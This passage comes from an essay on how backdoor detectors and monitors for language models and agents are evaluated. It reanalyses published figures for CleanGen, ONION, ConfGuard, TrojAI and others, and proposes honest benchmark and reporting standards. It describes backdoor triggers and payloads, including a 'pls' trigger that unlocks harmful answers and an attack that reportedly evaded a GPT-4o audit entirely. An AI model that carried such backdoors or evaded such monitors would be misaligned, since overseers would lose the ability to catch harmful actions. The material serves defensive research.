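|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanGen, tested by Li and colleagues | Alpaca and Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | Open-ended replies | Biased opinions, brand names, a line of code, harmful answers | ASR of 20–77% before and 0–3% after |
| CleanGen, tested by Wang and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | CommonsenseQA questions | A download command | TPR 80%, FPR 54% |
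| ONION, tested by Qi and colleagues | Small text classifiers | Labelling reviews, tweets and news | A wrong label | ASR down by over 40 points, accuracy by about 1 |
| ONION, tested by Wang and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | SIQA questions | A download command | TPR 4%, FPR 10% |

By its developers' figures, CleanGen prevented 94% to 100% of the attacks that succeeded without it. This resembles a TPR, but it has no matching FPR. CleanGen's effect on ordinary answers was instead measured with a quality score, which hardly changed.

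### Turning a removal tool into a detector

Wang and colleagues calculated a TPR and an FPR for CleanGen by running each prompt with and without CleanGen and measuring how similar the two outputs were in meaning. They counted a prompt as flagged if the similarity was below 0.4.

This rule can count a successful removal as a miss. Suppose the payload is "Click this link for more information" with a link to an attacker's address, and CleanGen replaces the address with a harmless one. The attack has failed, but the original and edited sentences are so similar that the rule raises no alarm. The rule can also count a harmless rewording as a false alarm.

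CleanGen's results depended heavily on the payload. On UltraChat, its average true positive rate was 71% for the download command and 74% for a snippet of web page code, but only 16% for a sentence recommending a link. An English sentence probably resembles an ordinary reply more than a shell command does, which makes it harder for a similarity test to detect.

The high FPR on CommonsenseQA may have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues had trained their models to answer with "The answer is", followed by the option. A reference model without that training might find those words unlikely, and CleanGen would then replace them even in clean answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two models differed too much in size and training. Their reference model added about 7,000 MB of memory, enough for fewer than 4 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each, whereas Li and colleagues used reference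 models with 7 or 13 billion. On UltraChat, CleanGen's FPR was only 2.4%.

Li and colleagues also claim a low FPR, but they measure it per token. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in ordinary replies. If it replaced 5% of them independently, a detector that flagged every altered reply would flag about 92% of ordinary 50-token replies. In one test, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered replies than in ordinary ones, because the payload was a single short line in a longer program. Counting replacements would have singled out the wrong replies, yet CleanGen cut that attack's ASR from 45% to zero.

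The two papers also report different slowdowns. Li and colleagues found that generation took 1.30 times as long per token with CleanGen, on average, while Wang and colleagues found that it took 2.42 times as long per reply. In the original tests, the average ranged from 1.30 to 1.93 depending on how many tokens CleanGen checked at once, a setting that Wang and colleagues don't report.

For ONION, Wang and colleagues counted a detection if the payload disappeared once ONION had deleted its suspicious words. The original paper contains enough detail to show how much this choice matters. Qi and colleagues ran ONION on 912 film reviews with a rare-word trigger, all of which the backdoored model had mislabelled. Here are three reasonable ways to count the detections:

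| What counts as a detection | Reviews | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| ONION deletes at least one word | 709 of 912 | 78% |
| ONION deletes a trigger word | 690 of 912 | 76% |
| The model no longer gives the attacker's label | 565 of 912 | 62% |

The first rule would also flag 29% of clean reviews, because ONION often deletes harmless rare words. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of the third rule, which gives the lowest TPR. A clean prompt has no payload that could disappear, so it shouldn't raise a false alarm under that rule. But the paper reports FPRs of up to 37.5% for ONION on SIQA, so the researchers may have scored clean prompts differently.

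Other papers have made other choices. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the change in perplexity as a suspicion score for the whole input. *RAP* (2021) compares ONION with its rivals at the same FPR and finds it satisfactory against rare words but not against natural sentences. The thresholds differ too:

- Qi and colleagues tuned theirs on a validation set, to delete as much as possible without hurting accuracy.
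- *WeDef* (2022) holds out some correctly labelled data to tune the threshold.
- *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) sets it with clean data alone, and reports removal and detection separately.
- Wang and colleagues used a fixed drop in perplexity of 5.

A reader who found "ONION's detection rate" in several of these papers would be comparing different tools under one name.

### A backdoor that may not have needed its trigger

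ONION did poorly on most of the triggers in ConfGuard's tests because four of the five were sentence structures or literary styles, which contain no odd word to delete. But the fifth was a rare word such as "mn", which Qi and colleagues had also used. On SIQA, ONION's TPR for this trigger was 66% when the payload was web page code and less than 4% when it was the download command. ONION examines only the prompt, so changing the payload shouldn't affect which words it deletes.

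The published percentages suggest that the false positive rates were calculated from 29 cases. ONION, ConfGuard and CleanGen had false positive rates of 6.89%, 13.79% and 51.72% on CommonsenseQA with the same trigger and command. If the researchers truncated the percentages instead of rounding them, these are 2, 4 and 15 out of 29. None of them is possible with the 1,221 questions in the test set. The three true positive rates fit a total of 2,413 cases. Adding the 29 gives 2,442, twice 1,221, which is the number of prompts we would expect if the researchers asked every question once with the trigger and once without it.

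These tests count any output with the full payload as poisoned, even if the prompt had no trigger, which probably explains the missing clean questions. This model probably produced the payload for at least 1,192 of the 1,221 questions without a trigger, an untriggered rate of about 98%. On SIQA, the false positive rates of ONION and ConfGuard match 36 and 7 false positives out of 96 clean outputs, which would mean an untriggered rate of at least 95%.

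The paper doesn't report untriggered rates, so this is our reconstruction, and there could be another explanation. If it is right, ONION could not have succeeded in these tests, because deleting a trigger can't remove a payload that appears without it. ONION's 4% average would then combine results from a faulty backdoor with results from four kinds of trigger it was never designed to find. CleanGen's 51.72%, one of the five rates behind its 54% average, would be based on 29 answers.

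Wang and colleagues were still right to run all the defences on the same models, which was better than comparing CleanGen's attack success rate from one paper with ConfGuard's true positive rate from another. But a shared test ranks defences fairly only if the attack works as intended and the scoring rule suits every defence.

### Detectors tested by their own developers

Many detectors have been tested only by the people who built them. Arai (2026), in *Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System*, reported a 100% detection rate and no false positives for a system in which an auditor checks the work of three cooperating agents. Here is what a reader can learn about that claim, and about those for ConfGuard and CleanGen:

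| | Arai | Wang and colleagues (ConfGuard) | Li and colleagues (CleanGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Missing | 800 to 3,340 examples, calculated from the rate | Depends on earlier papers, which supplied the models |
| Poisoning rate | Missing | 10% in the main tests | Depends on the same papers |
| Unit judged | An agent's action and stated reasoning | One output | One token |
| Criterion for a successful attack | Missing | Full payload in the output | Reply contains what the attacker wanted |
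| ASR without the defence | Missing | Missing | 20–77% |
| FPR | 0 of 5 tasks | Averages from 1.4% to 18.6% | Missing for whole replies |
| Time figure | "0.00 ms", with 200% overhead | Time per reply of up to 50 tokens | Time per token, relative to no defence |
| Access | Agents' reasoning and actions, plus a trusted auditor | Probability of each output token | Token probabilities and a second model with the same tokenizer |
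| Code or data | Missing | Public question sets, but no code | Code released |

Arai's perfect score comes from five attacks and five harmless tasks. A system that caught only 55% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all five, and one that wrongly blocked 45% of harmless tasks would have the same chance of blocking none of the five.

Arai also gives the average times for a task and an audit as 0.00 milliseconds each, and the overhead as 200%. The paper describes agents based on models with about 7 billion parameters, which normally need several milliseconds to generate a single token. Either the timer failed or no language model generated any text during the timed runs. The 200% is a ratio between two numbers that both round to zero, so we can't use it to estimate how much the system would slow a real agent.

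The attacks in the logs also look scripted. The five attacks used different tasks and four trigger phrases, including "urgent priority" and "executive override", but all ended with the same list of five alarms and the same confidence score of 0.99. If Arai wrote the compromised agent's behaviour by hand, the test shows that the detection rules work on that behaviour, but not how well they would work against a trained backdoor. Without an ASR, we can't tell whether the agent had one.

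Arai acknowledges that the results are preliminary, that the triggers were controlled and that comparisons with other detectors are still to come. In the same conclusion, Arai describes the absence of false positives as "production-ready accuracy", a phrase that gives a very different impression when read without those limitations.

Company announcements pose the same problem when there is no paper to check. We could assess Microsoft's claim about its scanner's false alarms only because the researchers had published how many clean models they tested.

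### What "0% detected" means in an attack paper

Researchers presenting an attack, unlike those presenting a detector, have an incentive to report a low detection rate, because it makes their work more impressive. *DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of nearly 100% and a detection rate of 0% for its attack on agents.

The 0% applies only to the audits used in the test, in which a language model, GPT-4o, read the agent's memory and results. The test doesn't show how often a monitor that watched network connections would catch the attack.

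The abstract doesn't give the audit's FPR or its detection rate for other attacks. We need both, because an audit that never raised an alarm would also have a detection rate of 0%. If the same audit caught 90% of ordinary backdoors and flagged 1% of clean runs (invented numbers), a 0% detection rate against the new attack would be strong evidence that the attack evades the audit.

Some papers test an attack against a detector that is unlikely to catch it. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tests ONION against a trigger that preserves sentence structure. ONION missed far more poisoned sentences than it caught, which the paper calls unsurprising. This result is useful to anyone who relies on ONION, but it doesn't show that the attack is undetectable.

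Researchers choose which attacks to test a new defence against and which detectors to test a new attack against, so "99% detected" and "0% detected" can both be true of the same detector. Averaging the two figures doesn't give a realistic estimate, because neither set of test cases was drawn from the attacks that users face.

### How careful researchers end up with flattering figures

A team can report an inflated score without being dishonest. Suppose it tries ten equally good settings, and chance makes their measured true positive rates (TPRs) vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 4.6 points above the true rate. If the team picks that setting using its test data and reports the score, the next laboratory will probably measure a lower one. Testing the chosen setting on fresh cases would remove this bias.

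Weak baselines also arise naturally, because researchers spend months adjusting their own method and perhaps a day setting up each competing one. They may not have the best reference model for a competing method, or know that its threshold needs tuning for each dataset. For example, Wang and colleagues write that CleanGen needs a completely clean second model, but Li and colleagues tested it with reference models that other attackers had backdoored, and the attack success rate stayed at 5% or less. Li and colleagues compared CleanGen mostly with general methods such as pruning and fine-tuning, not with other tools designed for open-ended replies.

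Abstracts also leave out details of the results. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that CleanGen has a lower ASR than all five rival defences for all five attacks, but in the full results at least one rival matches it on three of the five, to two decimal places. ConfGuard's abstract describes the defence's FPR as negligible "in the vast majority of cases", but omits the average of 18.6% for the Qwen model on CommonsenseQA.

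Results from a single training run also depend on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the ASR can vary widely between random seeds, so two laboratories could follow the same recipe and give their detectors very different backdoors to find.

Published results can be too high even when every team reports exactly what it measured. Suppose 20 teams each test a detector with an actual TPR of 70% on 20 poisoned models. By chance, about two of them will measure 85% or more. If only those two publish, every published figure will be too high. Vendors also have a commercial reason to select good results.

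The attacks also vary from paper to paper. Feng and colleagues call research on agent backdoors "fragmented", with most studies examining only one way into the agent. Li and colleagues tested five attacks, and Wang and colleagues tested five others.

### Why self-reported figures are still worth having

When a tool is new, the developer's figure is often the only one available. Waiting for independent tests could leave users without a useful defence for months, and early publication lets outsiders check the developer's claims. Wang and colleagues could test CleanGen partly because its developers had described it in detail and released the code.

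Developers also know how to run their tools properly. If CleanGen did badly on CommonsenseQA because of a poorly matched reference model, the developers' results may be closer to what a careful user would get. And the best data for measuring false alarms, such as records of customers' agents at work, are often confidential.

Confidentiality doesn't prevent a company from publishing counts. "We flagged 46 of 50 backdoored agents and 12 of 4,000 clean runs" (invented numbers) reveals nothing about a customer, though it does reveal that the two rates use different units. To make such a figure usable, the company would also have to state:

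- what the detector judged, and what it was allowed to know
- how often the attacks worked with the detector switched off, with and without the trigger
- when the company fixed the threshold, and on which data
- which version of the tool it tested, and how many settings it tried

An outside tester could then run that version on the confidential data inside the company and publish only the counts. If Wang and colleagues had published counts for each trigger and payload, readers would not have had to work out from three percentages that a false positive rate might be based on 29 answers.

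## What would an honest benchmark and report contain?

Several existing benchmarks measure some of what a backdoor detection claim depends on. Hughes and colleagues compare ToxScreen with five other benchmarks for language models. By their count, BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench cover five types of trigger each and PADBench covers four, but all three keep the poisoning rate fixed. PoisonBench varies the rate but has only one type of trigger. They list PoisonForge as varying the rate in their table but describe its rate as fixed in their text.

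ToxScreen varies both the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate, although most of its models have a rate of 10%. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the size used in one of the experiments, its rates of 1%, 5% and 10% amount to 10, 50 and 100 poisoned examples. The count and the rate rise together, so a change in detection could be due to either.

Benchmarks for agents mostly measure attacks. Agent Security Bench (2024), an early one, combined backdoors, memory poisoning and prompt injection in one test. BackdoorAgent, the test bed built by Feng and colleagues, logs every step of a run, as a test of detection delay requires, but its published results include no delays. The researchers varied the share of poisoned memory entries only to measure its effect on the attack success rate (ASR).

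Their one test of detection used the probabilities of output tokens, which ConfGuard and CleanGen also use. On average, the attacker's tokens were only slightly more probable than other tokens, and a detector based on this did modestly better than chance. This is weak evidence against ConfGuard, because most of the benchmark's attacks work through the agent's prompts, memory or tools and don't change the model's weights, so the model has had no chance to memorise a payload.

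ClawTrojan and MemoryDojo could supply the missing delays if somebody ran detectors on their attacks and published the alarm times.

### What TrojAI learned from hidden tests

The longest experience with hidden tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from tiny classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

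Competing teams received a public set of models for training their detectors. They then submitted each detector to NIST, the US standards institute, as a container (a self-contained software package). NIST ran the container offline on models the teams had never seen. If the teams had had access to the test models, people could have inspected them by hand, and the score would have measured their skill as well as the detector's performance. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard, and after each round the evaluators studied the conditions under which the detectors worked.

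Detectors often overfit to quirks of one round despite the use of hidden models, and many were very sensitive to changes in learning rate or the number of epochs. Combining several detectors improved scores on the test models, but the gains on a further holdout set were inconsistent. NIST warns that the leaderboard results don't indicate the general quality of a detector.

Some of the quirks came from how the evaluators built the backdoors. In one round, the models had seen fixed trigger phrases so often that they completed them from the first word. Given "mercury", a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", so a detector could find the trigger just by letting the model write. For a later round, the evaluators replaced the fixed responses with a change in meaning, where the triggered model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one it had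 made up.

The entry requirements also made the test easier. The first round on large language models only accepted poisoned models in which every backdoor had an ASR above 95%. Four teams' best detectors separated the poisoned test models from the clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The evaluators later tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors had fallen short of 95%. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

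By contrast, in an earlier round on question answering, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05, even though the weaker backdoors there were much weaker. Neither result settles how well detectors handle weak backdoors, especially since the language model comparison used so few models. But a benchmark that excludes every weak backdoor can't be used to measure this at all.

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A clean image classifier can learn to associate cows with grass, and detectors sometimes flag such accidental shortcuts as backdoors. Detectors also flagged models that simply made many mistakes. The evaluators tried to make all their models accurate so that a detector couldn't score well just by finding the inaccurate ones.

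The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in recovering triggers, is much less informative. According to Hughes and colleagues, it covers only attackers who try to instil harmful behaviour. A good score wouldn't show whether a detector can find a backdoor with a milder payload, such as biased advice about cloud vendors. TrojAI is also limited, because it didn't cover agents based on language models.

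### Building the test models

A benchmark for attacks through training data should vary the poison count and the size of the dataset separately. Here is a small grid, in which the dataset size includes the poison:

| Poisoned examples | Rate in 10,000 examples | Rate in 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |

If detection depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, the true positive rates (TPRs) within each row will be similar. If it depends mainly on the poisoning rate, the two settings at 1% will be similar, even though one has ten times as many poisoned examples. With ten random seeds per setting, the grid requires 60 models for one attack. A pilot run should first find the counts at which that attack begins to work.

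The benchmark should next prove that each backdoor is installed by comparing its ASR with the untriggered rate and a clean control. Models in which the attack failed should stay in the benchmark under a separate label. An alarm on one of them may show that the detector reacts to traces of poisoned training, which is useful to know but doesn't count as finding a backdoor. For working backdoors, the report should give TPRs by ASR range, such as below 50%, 50% to 95%, and above 95%.

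Clean controls should include models fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognising fine-tuning. Some of these controls should be designed to resemble backdoored models. For example, a coding model that begins every file with a company's licence notice has memorised a long fixed text, so it would be a hard test for ConfGuard.

A support assistant that gives a fixed reply to every legal question is an even harder case, because it does have a trigger and a set response. The behaviour is harmless if the company knows about it, but a customer who bought the model from a stranger might want an alarm. The benchmark should count such alarms as false, since nobody planted anything malicious, and report them separately so that customers can decide for themselves.

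The benchmark also needs to include backdoors introduced through fine-tuning data, pretraining data, direct edits to weights, memory entries and tool results. It should score each entry point separately, and a weight scanner's score for poisoned memory should be "not applicable" instead of zero.

The benchmark's models should be built from several base models. When TrojAI's evaluators planted backdoors in already trained models, the weights stayed close to those of the shared base model, which made detection easier for some weight scanners.

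### Recording what the agent did

For monitors, the test cases are complete agent runs. The benchmark should record the trigger's arrival, the start of the payload, the first irreversible action and the alarm, all by the same clock. This invented log is from a run in which the detector records its alarm without stopping the agent:

| Event | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A search result brings in the trigger | 4 | 21.3 s |
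| The agent starts to write the attacker's command | 5 | 24.0 s |
| The detector raises an alarm | 5 | 24.6 s |
| The harness runs the command, which deletes a folder | 5 | 25.1 s |

The alarm comes 3.3 seconds after the trigger, 0.6 seconds after the start of the payload and 0.5 seconds before the harm. Anyone with the log can calculate whichever delay they need.

Each triggered run should be paired with a clean run of the same task, and some clean runs should contain a decoy. TrojAI's evaluators often put the trigger on images where it was supposed to do nothing, so that models had to learn the exact conditions of the attack. An agent benchmark could similarly take a file path that activates one model and put it in the project of a model that ignores it. A monitor that flags every run containing the path would then raise false alarms that ordinary clean runs would not reveal.

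### Keeping the test hidden

Developers would get a public set of labelled models and runs, along with clean data for choosing a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. They would then submit the detector with its threshold fixed. TrojAI relied mainly on AUROC and cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. Neither measure requires a developer to choose a threshold, so the developer of a detector with a perfect AUROC could still choose a bad one.

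The evaluator needs two hidden sets. The first is used for leaderboard scores, and each team may submit only a limited number of times, because teams can learn a little about the hidden cases even from a bare score. The second is used only once, to test final versions. Both should include triggers, payloads and original models that are missing from the public set. Most TrojAI rounds had separate test and holdout sets, but none of the three rounds on large language models had a holdout.

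TrojAI's ban on network connections would exclude auditors such as GPT-6 Astra, which run on their vendor's servers. An evaluator could let these auditors connect, but the vendor would then receive information about the hidden models, so those models should not be used in later tests of that vendor's tools.

A benchmark should report separate scores for its adaptive track, in which attackers can study each detector before they build their models. Averaging these scores with the rest would make the overall result depend on how many adaptive attacks the evaluator included.

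### How many cases are enough

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent clean cases. If its real false positive rate (FPR) were *f*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below *f*, the laboratory has to make that chance 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

For an FPR of 1%, this gives 299 clean cases. A single false alarm makes the requirement considerably higher:

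| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean cases with no false alarm | Clean cases with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FPR below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| FPR below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| FPR below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The middle column is approximately 3 ÷ *f*. Zero false alarms in 30 clean cases is consistent with an FPR of up to 9.5%. A filter for traffic in which one request in 10,000 is poisoned may need an FPR of 0.01%, and showing that takes about 30,000 clean cases with no false alarms.

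The same arithmetic applies to true positives. A scanner that flags 29 of 29 poisoned models probably has a TPR above 90%. If it flags nine of the ten poisoned models in one setting of the grid, its TPR for that setting could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. Testing ten models per setting is therefore enough to reveal a large drop in TPR but not a small one.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, but prompts given to the same model are not. Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on the same questions with many fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model. On CommonsenseQA, the FPR was 3.3% for one version and 60.1% for another. A laboratory that tested only the first version would have underestimated the FPR, even with a million questions, because ConfGuard happens to do well on that version.

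Statisticians account for this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the choice of model makes no difference and 1 if every prompt to a given model has the same result. With *k* prompts per model, the number of independent cases that the test is worth is roughly:

effective cases = all prompts ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

If a laboratory gives 300 clean prompts to each of 10 models and *ρ* is 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 97 independent cases. (A rough estimate of *ρ* from ConfGuard's published rates on CommonsenseQA is 0.1 to 0.2.) With no false alarms, the test supports a claim that the FPR is below about 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would support. More prompts would hardly help, because at this correlation 10 models can never provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent cases. Giving 10 prompts to each of 300 models also takes 3,000 prompts,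 but is equivalent to about 1,580 independent cases.

A hundred agent runs of one task in one project resemble each other, so a benchmark should have many tasks with a few runs each. A model scanner gives one verdict per model, so the sample size is the number of models, no matter how many prompts the scanner uses internally.

### A one-page form

Most of what a reader needs fits on one page. The form below covers one of ConfGuard's main tests, which uses the Llama model, SIQA questions and the download command. Blank cells mark what the paper doesn't state.

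| What to state | ConfGuard |
|---|---|
| **The detector** | |
| Case that it judges | One output |
| Access | Probability of each output token |
| Version tested, and code | |
| Threshold | More than 10 tokens in a row, each with a probability above 0.99 |
| When and on which data the developers fixed the threshold | |
| **The attack** | |
| Entry point | Fine-tuning data |
| Triggers | Rare words, a sentence structure, three literary styles |
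| Payload | One fixed command |
| Poison count and dataset size | 3,340 of 33,400 examples, calculated from a rate of 10% |
| Passes, learning rate, batch size | 3, 0.00005, 1 |
| Models trained per setting | |
| ASR without the detector | |
| Untriggered rate | |
| Payload rate of a clean control | |
| **The results** | |
| TPR | 99.43% on average, 97.22% to 100% by trigger |
| Number of poisoned cases, and number flagged | |
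| FPR on clean prompts to backdoored models | 1.65% on average, 0.09% to 7.29% by trigger |
| Number of clean cases, and number flagged | |
| FPR on clean models | |
| Overhead | 5.44 s per reply instead of 5.42 s (rare-word trigger only), up to 50 tokens |
| Hardware, and requests handled at once | |
| Delay from the payload to the alarm | |
| Share of attacks flagged before an irreversible action | |
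| **Harder tests** | |
| Attacks kept out of the tuning | |
| Adaptive attacks, with the attacker's knowledge and budget | |

For a memory attack, the poison count row would give the number of planted entries, the size of the memory store and the number of entries the agent retrieves. For an attack on the weights, it would give the number of edited weights instead.

Wang and colleagues could probably have filled in several of the blanks without another experiment. They needed the counts to calculate their percentages, and they presumably knew what hardware they used. They could have found the untriggered rate by counting how often the payload appeared in outputs they already had. Filling in other blanks would require new experiments, such as testing ConfGuard on clean models or on an agent that can run the command.

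A blank field doesn't make the other results wrong. Nobody would expect an early paper about filtering chat outputs to report the share of agent attacks caught before an irreversible action. But a company that wants to protect a coding agent can see from the blank that nobody has measured this yet, which is hard to tell from a TPR of 99.43%.

A vendor could also easily fill in a form misleadingly, for example by entering the best of ten thresholds or describing a weak attack as adaptive. If the vendor published a row for each case with its model, seed, score and verdict, outsiders could check the entries and recalculate the rates at another threshold.

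### What it would cost

Suppose a benchmark contains 60 models for each of four attacks through fine-tuning data, plus 300 clean models, for a total of 540. If each takes two hours to fine-tune on one GPU (an invented figure), training takes 1,080 GPU-hours, which a university group could manage. Testing could easily take longer. With 300 one-minute agent runs per model, the runs alone would take 2,700 hours, not counting the time needed to run a detector.

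Real projects also train many models that they never use. TrojAI left out 28,235 models, more than the 19,264 in its datasets, because they were extras or missed the accuracy requirements. Large models also need more storage. The 194 models in TrojAI's rounds on large language models were 1% of the total but took up a quarter of the storage.

Backdoors planted during pretraining would be by far the most expensive to include, because each model has to be trained from scratch. A benchmark could include only a few small models of this kind, so its results might not carry over to the largest ones.

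Hughes and colleagues released all of ToxScreen, including models that answer harmful requests when the user adds "pls". The release lets other researchers check the work, but it also gives everyone models with known ways around their safety training. To reduce this risk for agents, the payload in a public model could be a command that writes a marker file instead of one that deletes a folder.

But a harmless payload may behave differently from a real one. Safety training might make a model less likely to run a destructive command without making it less likely to create a marker file, so the ASR could be higher in the public models than in a realistic attack. The evaluator can keep some models with realistic payloads on its own isolated machines and check whether detectors do equally well on both sets of models. TrojAI's test server was a single machine with six GPUs, later four, so a hidden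 test doesn't require a data centre.

If the benchmark becomes popular, developers will tune their detectors to it. The evaluator can replace the hidden attacks every year, but then a lower score could mean either a harder test or a worse detector. Rerunning older detectors on the new attacks would help separate the two. TrojAI prepared for this by requiring official entries to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of models, so that an entry stays usable after its developers stop working on it.

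None of this has to delay useful tools. Developers can publish a detector after testing it on 30 clean models, as long as they claim an FPR below 10% rather than near zero.

### Where a small team could start

The easiest step is to run a detector with public code and fill in the form with the results. A team could do this without training a model, because ToxScreen's released models come with matched clean controls. The team could set a threshold on some of the controls, measure the FPR on the rest, and report how many backdoored models the detector caught in each ASR range.

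A team interested in agents could add alarm times to BackdoorAgent's logs and test two or three monitors on the same runs. The team could then measure detection delays and timely detection rates for attacks through planning, memory and tools, but would learn little about backdoors in the model itself.

A team with a few GPUs could fine-tune a small open model with one agent payload at three poison counts, using ten seeds for each. It could also train 30 clean controls, half of them for harmless behavior that resembles a backdoor. These 60 models would be enough to show whether a scanner that works at 1,000 poisoned examples fails badly at 100.
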